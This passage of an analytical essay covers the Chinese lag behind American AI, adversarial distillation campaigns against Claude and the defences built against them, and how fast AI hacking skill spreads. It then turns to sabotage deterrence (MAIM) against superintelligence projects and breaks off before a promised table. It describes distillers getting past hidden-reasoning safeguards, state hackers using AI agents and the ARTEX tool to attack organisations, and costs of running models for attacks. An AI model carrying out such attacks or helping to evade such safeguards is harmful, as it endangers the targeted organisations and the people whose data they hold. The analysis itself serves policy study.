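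The calculation depends on the growth of *effective compute*, which is the amount of computing that goes into a model multiplied by the efficiency of its methods. If a follower needs 13 months to make up a 16-fold difference, effective compute must grow by a factor of 16^(12/13), or about 13, every year. At that rate, a fourfold gain equals 6.5 months of growth, half as much as a 16-fold gain, because 4 × 4 = 16.

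Thirteenfold annual growth in effective compute is plausible. Common estimates are that developers use roughly four times as much compute for their largest models each year and that their methods become roughly three times as efficient, which together would make effective compute grow about twelvefold. The rate of efficiency gains is much harder to measure than the growth in compute. Epoch AI has pointed out that many disputes about AI depend heavily on that rate, including the one over how DeepSeek caught up with o1.

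Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* instead assumes that ten times the compute is worth one to two years, which implies that effective compute grows between 3.2-fold and tenfold a year. The next table shows the lag that the same 16-fold difference would produce at several growth rates. The last column subtracts a measured lag of 6.5 months from that figure to show how much time Chinese developers must be making up in other ways.

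| Yearly growth in effective compute | Basis | Lag from compute alone | Months made up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2-fold | Astral Codex Ten, slow end | 29 months | 22 |
| 10-fold | Astral Codex Ten, fast end | 14 months | 8 |
| 13-fold | Institute for Progress | 13 months | 6.5 |
| 30-fold | Hypothetical, very fast progress in methods | 10 months | 3 |

The compute ratio is also uncertain. Parrack estimates that the United States as a whole has about nine times as much compute as China. With thirteenfold growth, that advantage would be worth only about ten months, which would leave fewer than four months for Chinese companies to make up. If ChinaTalk is right that American companies are two months further ahead than their released models suggest, Chinese companies would have even less to make up.

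Whatever its size, this amount reflects everything that helps Chinese developers, including their own ideas. The Institute for Progress based its estimate of distillation's effect on experiments in which DeepSeek trained smaller models on R1's answers, rather than simply attributing the whole amount to distillation. Epoch AI concluded from the same experiments that distillation probably lets a developer get the same results with several times less compute, which is consistent with the institute's fourfold figure. But the benefit varied enormously between tests. To reach a given score, distilled models needed several times less compute on science questions and at least hundreds of times less on the MATH benchmark.

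R1 suggests that followers can save as much time in other ways. Epoch estimates that o1 used about ten times as much training compute as R1. At thirteenfold annual growth, that difference would be worth about 11 months, yet R1 came four months after o1's preview. DeepSeek therefore arrived about seven months earlier than the compute difference alone would imply, even though it could not copy o1's full reasoning. This is only one model at an unusual moment, and the estimate of o1's compute is rough.

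Chinese developers probably don't make up the difference by inventing better methods faster than American developers do. DeepSeek has found ways to save compute that labs elsewhere have adopted, but testing new methods takes a lot of compute, and American companies have more of it. They also pay more, with early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earning around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. When a Chinese company publishes a good idea, American companies can use it too.

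### The distillation campaigns

Developers often use distillation to make small versions of their own models. CNAS (2026), a Washington think-tank, calls extracting a rival's abilities without permission *adversarial distillation*. Adversarial distillation is attractive because American companies now spend more than half of their compute on *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries repeatedly to solve problems and learns from its successes. A Chinese company that collects the resulting answers can skip much of this trial and error. In one experiment, training a small DeepSeek model on 800,000 examples from the company's best model raised the small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6 to 45.8 percent, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

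In February 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all published reports of campaigns by Chinese companies. Toner (2026) told the US Senate's judiciary committee that Anthropic's was the most detailed. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It considered these accounts fraudulent, according to *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* (Wildeford and Bearman). About 13 million of the exchanges came from MiniMax, which concentrated on agentic coding. Epoch estimates that MiniMax could have obtained 100 billion *tokens*, the word fragments that models process. About four billion tokens are enough to distil R1.

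Anthropic's next report, in September, described much larger campaigns. Five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages in five months, and Alibaba accounted for more than 151 million exchanges. Anthropic had looked for new cases in the meantime, so the increase may partly reflect better detection. Only Anthropic can see its records, and it wants Congress to outlaw distillation on this scale. The figures also don't show how many of the messages were used to train a Chinese model or how much they improved it.

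### New defences

Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and look for patterns of use that suggest distillation. In August they learned that Chinese companies had found a way to obtain the hidden reasoning, and moved to block it. Anthropic also began charging for requests that Claude refuses, which makes failed attempts expensive. It reported that the new measures had cut the amount of data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, but might cost it 5 to 7 percent of its revenue. OpenAI reported that testers trying to recover hidden reasoning now succeed less than 1 percent of the time, down from 54 percent.

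These are early results from the companies that built the defences, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around them. A large grey market in China resells access to Claude, and some sellers also sell their customers' conversations as training data. Hiding the reasoning protects some skills better than others. A programmer who uses Claude has to see the code it writes and the steps it takes, so a distiller can see them too. Chinese developers can run that code to check whether it works, then train on the good examples.

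That may be why Chinese models are closest to American ones in programming. They are much weaker at hacking, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain this too. Anthropic and OpenAI restrict what their released models will do for hackers, so a distiller would find fewer examples of hacking to copy.

Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, a Washington research group, told the Hindustan Times that without distillation the gap could almost double. If the defences against distillation work as well as Anthropic claims, the lag should grow by several months during 2027. Z.ai has already partly blamed them for the delay to GLM-5.5. But new chip restrictions also took effect on 19 November, so it will be hard to tell how much of any increase comes from the defences and how much from the restrictions.

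### Doubts about distillation

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks the benefit of distillation is very uneven. He argues in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that it can quickly improve a skill that a developer doesn't have its own method to train. But he thinks most distillation is rather harmless work, such as using a model to clean up and refine existing data. He has also pointed out that a model usually needs large-scale trial and error of its own to reason well in many settings, so Chinese companies still have to build systems for reinforcement learning.

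Chan told a House committee that distillation does not fully explain Chinese progress. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) urges policymakers to find out how much distillation contributes to that progress before they restrict access to models. Anthropic attributes the closeness of Chinese models to talent and loopholes in export controls as well as to distillation.

The newsletter Interconnected argued that small companies such as Moonshot distil because they lack data, while big ones such as Alibaba have plenty from their other businesses. It noted that Anthropic had not caught any of the big companies doing so. Anthropic later accused Alibaba of running a campaign that was, by Anthropic's count, by far the largest, which weakens the argument considerably.

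ByteDance may provide a better test. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models, according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*. One report attributed the ban to fear of the White House. Another paraphrased Zhang as telling staff that distillation only reproduces what Claude can already do and would make Claude hard to overtake. ByteDance had the top Chinese model on Arena in March 2026. If it keeps that position without distilling, the sceptics will have a strong case, though ByteDance also has far more money and computing power than Moonshot or MiniMax.

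Even without distillation, American companies influence what Chinese ones work on. AI Under Heaven cites a source familiar with DeepSeek who thought the company would probably be developing self-driving cars if OpenAI had not launched ChatGPT in 2022. DeepSeek had also considered nuclear fusion and air taxis. Rivals can learn from a product launch that a line of research is worth pursuing, even if the model's reasoning is hidden.

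### Stolen secrets and stolen weights

Distillers use a service that anyone can buy, even if they break its rules, whereas taking a company's internal files is plainly theft. In one important case, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets in January 2026. He had copied confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while he had ties to companies in China. The conviction shows that one employee could take such material, but it gives little idea of how much time the files saved anyone.

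China is suspected of stealing a frontier model's weights, but this is unproven. If a Chinese company had released a stolen American model as its own, that model would have shown almost no lag, and Epoch has never measured a lag shorter than four months. But a government that stole weights might keep them for its own hackers and researchers, and public tests would not reveal the theft. Similarly, the Soviet Union had drawings of the American bomb from its agents four years before anyone could detect the result.

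Stolen weights would also go out of date. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* describes a forecast in which China steals both methods and finished models from American companies but still trails by three to six months through 2028, because it has too few chips to keep up with the next round of development.

### Forecasts for 2027

Several forecasters expect Chinese models to fall further behind. Ahmed reports that the lag could reach nine months because of export controls, the crackdown on distillation and immature Chinese AI chips. Epoch AI thought in April that the gap was unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years. American companies are building data centres with millions of chips and can use their models to speed up their own research. Epoch considered the research advantage small so far but expected it to grow.

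Some Chinese executives agree. Tang Jie of Z.ai has warned that the gap "is actually widening". According to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026), Chinese technology leaders were already playing down hopes of overtaking the Americans soon in January 2026, though they may also want Beijing to help them obtain more chips.

Earlier forecasts have also been wrong by expecting China to catch up too soon. In *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap*, published in May 2025, RAND expected Chinese models to match American ones that year. But in December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152 on Epoch's index and DeepSeek's V3.2 scored 145. RAND also expected the United States to keep an advantage in other ways, because export controls affect a country's whole AI industry more than any single model.

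Some people in Chinese AI companies think losing access to American models could help them in the long run. Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, told an interviewer in July 2024 that China would "forever be a follower" unless it learned to originate ideas instead of imitating. Zhang's ban at ByteDance follows the same reasoning. But Chinese developers who stop copying will still need more chips. Soviet computer designers who did not copy IBM fell behind anyway because they lacked good components.

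## How fast AI hacking skill spreads to states with small budgets

Few states have China's money, engineers or stock of chips. The United States and China control about 90 percent of frontier AI computing power, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). Other states can't hope to lead, but they may soon be able to do what the leaders could do a few months or years earlier.

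Hacking is a good capability to track because the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested many models on the same tasks. States with small budgets also want the ability to hack. British intelligence estimates that about 100 states have acquired commercial hacking tools, according to SC Media UK's *State hackers eclipse criminal gangs in UK attacks*.

### The Last Ones

AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attacker has to complete 32 steps across about 20 computers, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Nobody defends the network, and AISI deliberately left a route through it.

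In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack. Anthropic at first gave the model only to partners in critical industries, but the capability did not stay scarce for long. According to Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed at about the same level in AISI's tests. By late July four publicly released closed models had finished the attack, and the best two succeeded in six and seven of their ten attempts.

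That month Kimi K3, the Chinese open-weight model, finished it in one of ten attempts. This first success came about three months after AISI's report on Mythos Preview, when Moonshot was about to let anyone download Kimi K3.

Kimi K3 was still much weaker than the best American models. It reached step 17 on average, while they reached step 28.5. The Decoder reports that in a separate test of exploiting 41 known software flaws, Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and the leading American models averaged about 76 percent. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious result on any of the flaws, while the best models achieved it on 20.

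One success in ten attempts is also weak evidence, because it is consistent with a true success rate from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. If the true rate is 10 percent, an attacker who tries ten times has about a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once. In the simulation a failed attempt costs only money, but on a real network it might alert the defenders.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, also published in July, is a broader comparison of two other Chinese open-weight models with closed American ones. It used 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill, along with simulated networks such as The Last Ones.

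| Open-weight model | Short tasks | Simulated networks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Level with Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, released almost 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

AISI used these results to estimate that open-weight models lag by four to seven months. DeepSeek's lag on The Last Ones was longer, since its model did worse than an American model that was seven months older and was not the best of its time.

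*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that the length of hacking tasks models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four to seven months ahead can complete tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded that trend. AISI warned that its July estimate could not show whether open-weight models would make the same jump.

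### The frontier moves on

While open-weight models were catching up on The Last Ones, AISI spent five months building a harder network called Zero Energy, with much stronger protection and no deliberate route through it. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

On 1 December, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved Zero Energy in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). A typical successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 with GPT-6 Astra.

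The test was easier than an attack on a real company. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no security staff were watching, and a mistake in the network's set-up gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. AISI still regards the results as a minimum, because the models carried out original security research that it had not seen from earlier models.

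AISI plans to test other companies' models on Zero Energy. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind the best closed models, one of them should solve it by about July 2027. By then the best closed models will probably have improved further.

### Two effects of cheaper training

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives reasons to expect this pattern. Chips do more calculations per dollar every year, and developers find methods that need fewer calculations, so training a model to a fixed standard keeps getting cheaper. Training a program to recognise images from a standard collection with 93 percent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

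Pilz et al. distinguish two effects of falling costs. The *access effect* is that more people and states can afford a given level of performance. The *performance effect* is that everyone, including those who already spend the most, gets a better model for the same money.

Suppose a company spends $1 billion training a model and a state can spend $5 million. The state wants a capability that costs $100 million, 20 times its budget. If training costs fall threefold a year, the state can afford the capability after 2.7 years. But by then the company's $1 billion buys what would have cost $20 billion at the start. The company still has 200 times as much to spend, so it can develop new capabilities that the state cannot afford.

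The difference grows if the company also raises its spending. Woodward and Rogoyski say the cost of the most advanced models rises by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. At that rate, a 200-fold difference in spending would grow to about 1,300-fold to 6,000-fold over 2.7 years.

The leaders lose their advantage only where better performance stops being useful. Pilz and colleagues cite programs that read handwritten digits, which have been more than 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s. Breaking into a badly protected network may be similar, because an attacker who already controls the network gains little from a better model. A well-protected network is different because its defenders keep improving its security and may be using the newest models too.

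### How much depends on compute

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, measured how far better methods can replace spending on compute. They compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They estimated how much of each model's score came from compute, from methods shared across the field, from the company's own methods (its "secret sauce"), and from anything else about the model.

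At the frontier, compute accounted for 80 to 90 percent of performance. The best models at the end of the period had used roughly 5,000 times as much compute as the best at the start. Over the same period, shared improvements in methods had the same effect as only a 7.5-fold increase in compute. A state with little compute therefore can't expect to reach the frontier through better methods alone.

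Methods matter much more for a state that wants to reach an older standard. The compute needed for a low fixed score on the test fell 50-fold among the major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold when small developers are included. Some companies needed up to 61 times less compute than others to train small models of the same quality, and efficiency varied greatly even within one company.

These figures give a rough estimate of how long the state in the example would have to wait. The wait in years is the logarithm of 20 divided by the logarithm of the factor by which the cost falls each year.

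| Yearly fall in training cost | Basis | Wait for a capability costing 20 times the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Roughly the rate of shared improvements in methods | 2.7 years |
| 6-fold | Major developers' savings at a fixed score | 1.7 years |
| 16-fold | Hypothetical | 1.1 years |
| 60-fold | Savings at a fixed score, small developers included | 9 months |

The yearly rates are approximate, because Mertens and colleagues report totals for the whole period. The 6-fold and 60-fold rates are calculated by spreading the savings over the full 2.2 years from January 2023 to March 2025. If the savings came sooner, the yearly rates were higher.

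The fastest rate is a poor guide to how quickly hacking skill spreads. The fixed score was only 15 percent, which models had already passed in January 2023, and a long attack on a network may depend more on compute than a test question does. Small developers may also have used larger models to train their own. The study lists these "teacher models" as a possible source of a company's advantage but does not include the cost of training them in the cost of the smaller model. A state without access to such a teacher might have to wait much longer.

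The table also equates compute with money. Pilz and his co-authors report that AI chips doubled their performance per dollar about every two years, which would shorten the wait. A state that has to buy smuggled chips may see prices rise instead, as Chinese buyers did in 2026. The budget also has to cover engineers and failed experiments, not just the final training run.

### What it costs to run someone else's model

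AISI found that open-weight models are four to seven months behind, and at every rate in the table the state waits longer than that. A state that only wants to use the capability can wait for a Chinese company to release a suitable model. The company pays for the training, whereas Pakistan had to build its own plant even with stolen designs. The company can't take the weights back, and users can remove most of the safeguards.

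Running the model still costs money, though not much for a single attack. AISI found that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

A state that made 10,000 such attempts a day would spend about $168 million a year with GLM-5.2, or $4.3 million with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek V4 Pro would probably succeed less often, since it did worse on the simulated networks. A state could save money by using it for easy targets and GLM-5.2 for difficult ones.

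A state that doesn't want a foreign company to see what it is doing also needs its own computers. Even when compressed to half a byte each, as is common, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters fill 1.4 terabytes. A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has about 1.1 terabytes of fast memory, so the state would need at least two. At the prices sellers in mainland China asked in October 2026, two servers would cost about $1.8 million. Most governments could easily afford that, though it would be a large sum for a criminal gang.

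Skilled people may be harder to get. In 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent to attack about 30 organisations, and the agent did 80 to 90 percent of the detailed work. Only a few of the attacks succeeded, and people had to check the results because the model sometimes made them up. The most advanced operations will probably remain with states that can adapt or build their own models, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs the future of cyber threats*.

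Closed models are a less dependable choice for a foreign government. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to provide its two most advanced models to any foreigner. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller states keep open-weight models as one protection against losing access this way. But those states would depend on Chinese companies continuing to publish their best models. If the companies stopped, the training costs in the table would matter again.

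### Cheap models in real attacks

Attackers were using language models to carry out cyberattacks before any open-weight model was as good as Mythos Preview. In the summer of 2026 a Chinese engineer published ARTEX, a free program that uses a language model to do much of the work of an attack. It was meant for testing network security, but the FBI warned on 13 November that attackers had been using it since at least August. They mostly ran it with Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's inexpensive Flash models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*.

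Both states and criminals used ARTEX, which let people with little technical skill attack several targets at once. In one case, attackers took personal information about some 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, reports that ARTEX continued to spread after its author withdrew it in October, because others had kept copies.

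Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) noticed more attacks using AI tools from September. According to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, the attackers were quickly finding simple weaknesses that organisations had neglected for years, such as easily guessed passwords. The attacks did not rely on newly discovered flaws.

A poor state that wants to attack badly protected organisations gains little by waiting for a better model. The lag of open-weight models behind the best closed models matters more when targets are well protected. However, in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, the NCSC's Peter Haigh says AISI's results do not show that a model could evade "a capable security operations team".

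### What defenders did with the time

AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview gave some companies that time. Anthropic said the model had found critical flaws in every major operating system and web browser. If the makers fix those flaws and their customers install the fixes, weaker models that arrive later can't exploit them. Pilz and his co-authors had suggested using the strongest models this way, but warned that it might not work in fields such as biotechnology, where attack may be much easier than defence.

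Governments mostly used the time to issue warnings and prepare programmes. AISI and the NCSC developed harder tests, and the NCSC urged organisations to improve their basic security. In November the British government promised £130 million for a new vulnerability centre and the start of a National Cyber Shield, according to The News International's *AI malware attacks likely within 2 years*. *FBI's Countershift cyber campaign focuses on thwarting attackers' use of AI tools* (Otto, 2026) reported on 1 December that the FBI had started a 90-day campaign to help organisations defend themselves. By then attackers had been using ARTEX for more than three months.

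Defenders can do much of what they need to without a frontier model. Among large organisations, 88 percent of the incidents in the NCSC's latest annual report began in one of four ways, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. Haigh told organisations to take old systems offline if they can't protect them and to deal with vulnerabilities within hours rather than days. He acknowledged that none of this advice was new.

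Even a short lead can be useful if defenders start work at once. Suppose a hospital needs nine months to replace its vulnerable systems, and attackers get an open-weight model that can break into them four months after the first closed model that can. If the hospital starts when the closed model appears, it is exposed for five months. With a lead of seven months, it would be exposed for two. If it waits until the first attacks to start, it is exposed for the full nine months, however long the lead was.

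The work also remains useful after the lead ends, because a hospital that has replaced its old systems is safer against later models too. It may still have to respond to new kinds of attack, and the experience with Zero Energy suggests that these can arrive within months.

States with small budgets also have to defend their own networks, and many have old systems and few specialists. A four-month American lead gives them time to repair those networks only if someone tells them which flaws the newest models can find. When Anthropic switched off its models in June, businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning.

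## Threats to sabotage a rival's AI project

A state that can't catch up with the leader might try to stop it instead. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI), argues that great powers would do this to one another. It calls the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) that many strategists credit with keeping the nuclear powers at peace. Under MAIM, a government would not bid for dominance through AI because it would expect its rivals to disable the project, by cyberattack or, if necessary, by striking its data centres.

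The bid they had in mind was for *superintelligence*, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly every intellectual task. They thought the likeliest route was an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems do AI research without human help and each generation builds a better one. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restated the argument in answer to its critics. It depends on five claims:

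1. A state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all the others, including those with nuclear weapons.
2. Its rivals will foresee this and will prefer the risks of sabotage. They will also fear that the leader might lose control of the AI.
3. They can tell in time that a project is becoming dangerous.
4. They can disable it.
5. The leader, knowing all this, will hold back.

Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is less like mutual assured destruction (MAD) than its name suggests. Under MAD a state retaliates after an attack, whereas under MAIM it attacks first to prevent something worse. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. American intelligence estimated that the action added about half a year to the time Iran would need to build a bomb.

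Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, assigns probabilities to the steps of the argument, with China as the saboteur. He gives a 70 percent chance that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China expects that, he gives a 60 percent chance that its attacks delay American AI by at least six months, and if they do, a 60 percent chance that the United States backs down. Multiplying the three gives 25 percent, which he describes as the chance of a delay of six months or more. But by his own definitions, the delay requires only the first two steps, so its probability is 42 percent. The figures are one researcher's guesses, but they imply that China is more likely to slow an American project than to make the United States give it up.

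### Whether superintelligence would be decisive

Chinese companies are only about half a year behind, but Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a recursion, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, could turn even a short lag into an enormous gap in ability and let one side dominate the other.

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects superintelligence to arrive more slowly, in many small steps and at different times in different fields, and thinks many of its discoveries will take years to test and manufacture. Nuclear weapons might also protect a state that had fallen behind. The political scientist James Fearon, cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), thinks countermeasures could preserve a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence. Delaney adds that an attempt to disable an entire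 arsenal would probably miss some warheads, perhaps dozens.

Deterrence depends on what the rival believes. According to Mazarr, most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which putting AI to use counts as much as having the best model. Delaney finds that influential people in China are more sceptical than Americans that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence. As long as these views hold, Beijing has little reason to risk a war over an American data centre. A sudden American breakthrough could change them, possibly too late for sabotage to work.

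### Seeing how close a rival is

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that either Washington or Beijing could reliably follow the other's progress. Intelligence services can count chips and data centres, but those counts don't reveal a better method of developing AI. Arnold's example is DeepSeek's R1, which surprised senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations.

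R1 is weaker evidence than it seems, because DeepSeek was catching up with a kind of model that OpenAI had already shown. Followers can often save computing power in ways that a leader can't. Mertens and colleagues found that performance at the frontier depends mostly on computing power, so a project aiming far beyond today's models would probably need data centres too large to hide. A rival could see the data centres but would have more trouble finding out what the chips inside were doing.

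Arnold describes a scenario in which American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing towards superintelligence, when it is really preparing a national cloud-computing service. Washington might then sabotage a harmless project. If analysts instead missed a real breakthrough, their country could lose its independence. Officials who aren't sure therefore have a reason to strike early, and each side knows that the other does too.

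China can observe American AI projects more easily than the United States can observe Chinese ones. American AI companies have poor security and work in an open society. Chinese companies are harder to infiltrate, though they publish many of their best models. MAIM is therefore more plausible as a Chinese threat against the United States than as an American threat against China.

A government can't fully protect its AI models and also leave them open to a rival's spying. A spy who can tell that an American company has begun recursive self-improvement may also be able to steal the model. Amodei and others want American companies to guard their models much more closely. By contrast, Delaney's list of policies for someone who prefers MAIM to an American race for superintelligence includes stopping short of the highest level of cybersecurity.

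The time a state has to respond depends on how quickly its rival's recursion runs. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months to years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, while some critics think it could take days or weeks. For example, if a recursion takes nine months, spies need three months to recognise it, and their government needs two more to decide and act, the government acts with four months left. If the recursion takes four months, the same government acts a month after it ends.

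### Defining the trigger

Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), the trigger for retaliation is a nuclear attack, which is unmistakable. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI development has no equally clear trigger. A leading state can advance in steps so small that none seems to justify a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing a red line at a huge fleet of AIs that engineers the next generation without human help. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects that this is about the last point at which a rival could react. It is also hard to tell when a company has crossed the line, because AI takes over research gradually. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues wrote that the early stages of such self-improvement had arguably begun, since coding agents already did much of the engineering.

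Drawing the line at a model's abilities has problems too. A developer that sets out to make a better programming assistant will probably also make a better AI researcher. Even developers have trouble predicting what a new model will be able to do, and they can improve it considerably after its main training. A foreign government would have to assess the model's current and potential abilities from a distance.

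In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a threat can work without a precise trigger. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, and no rival has tested the threat by taking down the power grid.

The blackout example supports Hendrycks and Khoja's argument less than they suggest. A state that blacks out another country knows that it has done something grave, but a company that automates one more part of its research may not realize that it has alarmed a foreign government. Hendrycks and Khoja would rely on talks between governments and, if those fail, on mild sabotage as a warning. They also say that MAIM works even if nobody can identify the saboteur. Anonymous sabotage may still do the intended damage, but engineers can't learn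 from an unexplained failure which line they have crossed.

*Superintelligence Strategy* also suggests that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. An essay published by MIRI, as its author's view rather than the institute's, argues that this is circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. The essay proposes drawing the line much earlier, at the factories that make advanced chips or at large concentrations of computing power, which other states could see more easily. But a line there would stop advanced AI altogether, along with many of its benefits, so the leader would have to give up far more. In *Time* in 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky similarly proposed that countries sign a moratorium on frontier AI and be willing to bomb a data centre that violated it.

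### Whether sabotage can stop a project

Hendrycks and Khoja consider AI projects easy to sabotage. The data centres cost billions of dollars, and they are so large and give off so much heat that companies can't easily put them underground. The companies also depend on a fragile supply of chips, which Hendrycks and Khoja think a powerful state could block for months or years.

By contrast, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), researchers at the American policy institute RAND, questioned whether the threat was believable in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. According to Mazarr's summary, they argue that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. A state might need to hit far fewer to stop one company's project. But Wildeford and Delaney note that the developer could then move its training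 elsewhere, and that a determined government could spread the work over many sites or move it to protected ones.

Cyberattacks carry less risk of war but probably achieve less. Developers watch a training run closely and can go back to the last good version if someone tampers with it. An attack meant to damage the chips would have to reach many kinds of equipment under different owners before anyone switched it off. MIRI's essay notes that even Stuxnet damaged only a small share of the centrifuges it could have reached. In war games its author took part in, the United States and China sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both sides but stopped neither. The sample is small, as the essay acknowledges, and a game's result depends on its designers' assumptions.

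### The attacks on Amazon's data centres

Iranian drone strikes in 2026 provide some evidence about such threats. On 1 March, the day after that year's war began, drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Another drone struck near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. The Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, called this the first confirmed military attack on a large cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*.

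AWS divides each region into zones with separate power and cooling, so that its customers can keep working if one zone fails. The drones disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates. The strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and water used to put out fires damaged some equipment. Several companies and banks reported disruptions, although the damage at AWS might not have caused the banks' problems, according to The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026).

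AWS initially said it would need at least a day to fully restore power and connections. It also warned of a prolonged recovery, according to Goel's *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes* (2026). More than six months later, on 15 September, Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026) reported that AWS could not restore its Bahrain facility or one of its UAE zones. Some customers had permanently lost data, according to Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026).

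Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it targeted the Bahrain site because AWS ran American military work there. AWS did not comment. An American air force contractor said the most sensitive government work stays in the United States, but some contractors' data might have been affected.

The attacks show that a state with drones can put commercial data centres out of service for more than six months. They are much weaker evidence that a state could stop a rival's AI project. The damaged sites provided general services such as storage and databases, and AWS told customers to move their work to other regions. An AI developer with spare chips elsewhere could do the same, and it would have strong reason to keep copies of its model weights in several places. Iran was also already at war and striking targets across the Gulf. China would take a much greater risk by launching a preventive strike on a data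 centre in Virginia.

The Emirates are considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. If AI developers built theirs underground, a rival would need heavier weapons to reach them. The proposers of MAIM want states not to protect AI projects in this way, and to build data centres in remote places where an attack would kill fewer people.

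### How long a delay would last

How much a saboteur would have to destroy depends on how fast effective compute grows. That growth is about thirteenfold a year by the Institute for Progress's figures, or 3.2-fold on Astral Codex Ten's most cautious assumption. The table shows how long a developer would take to regain its previous effective compute after an attack if growth continued at the same rate.

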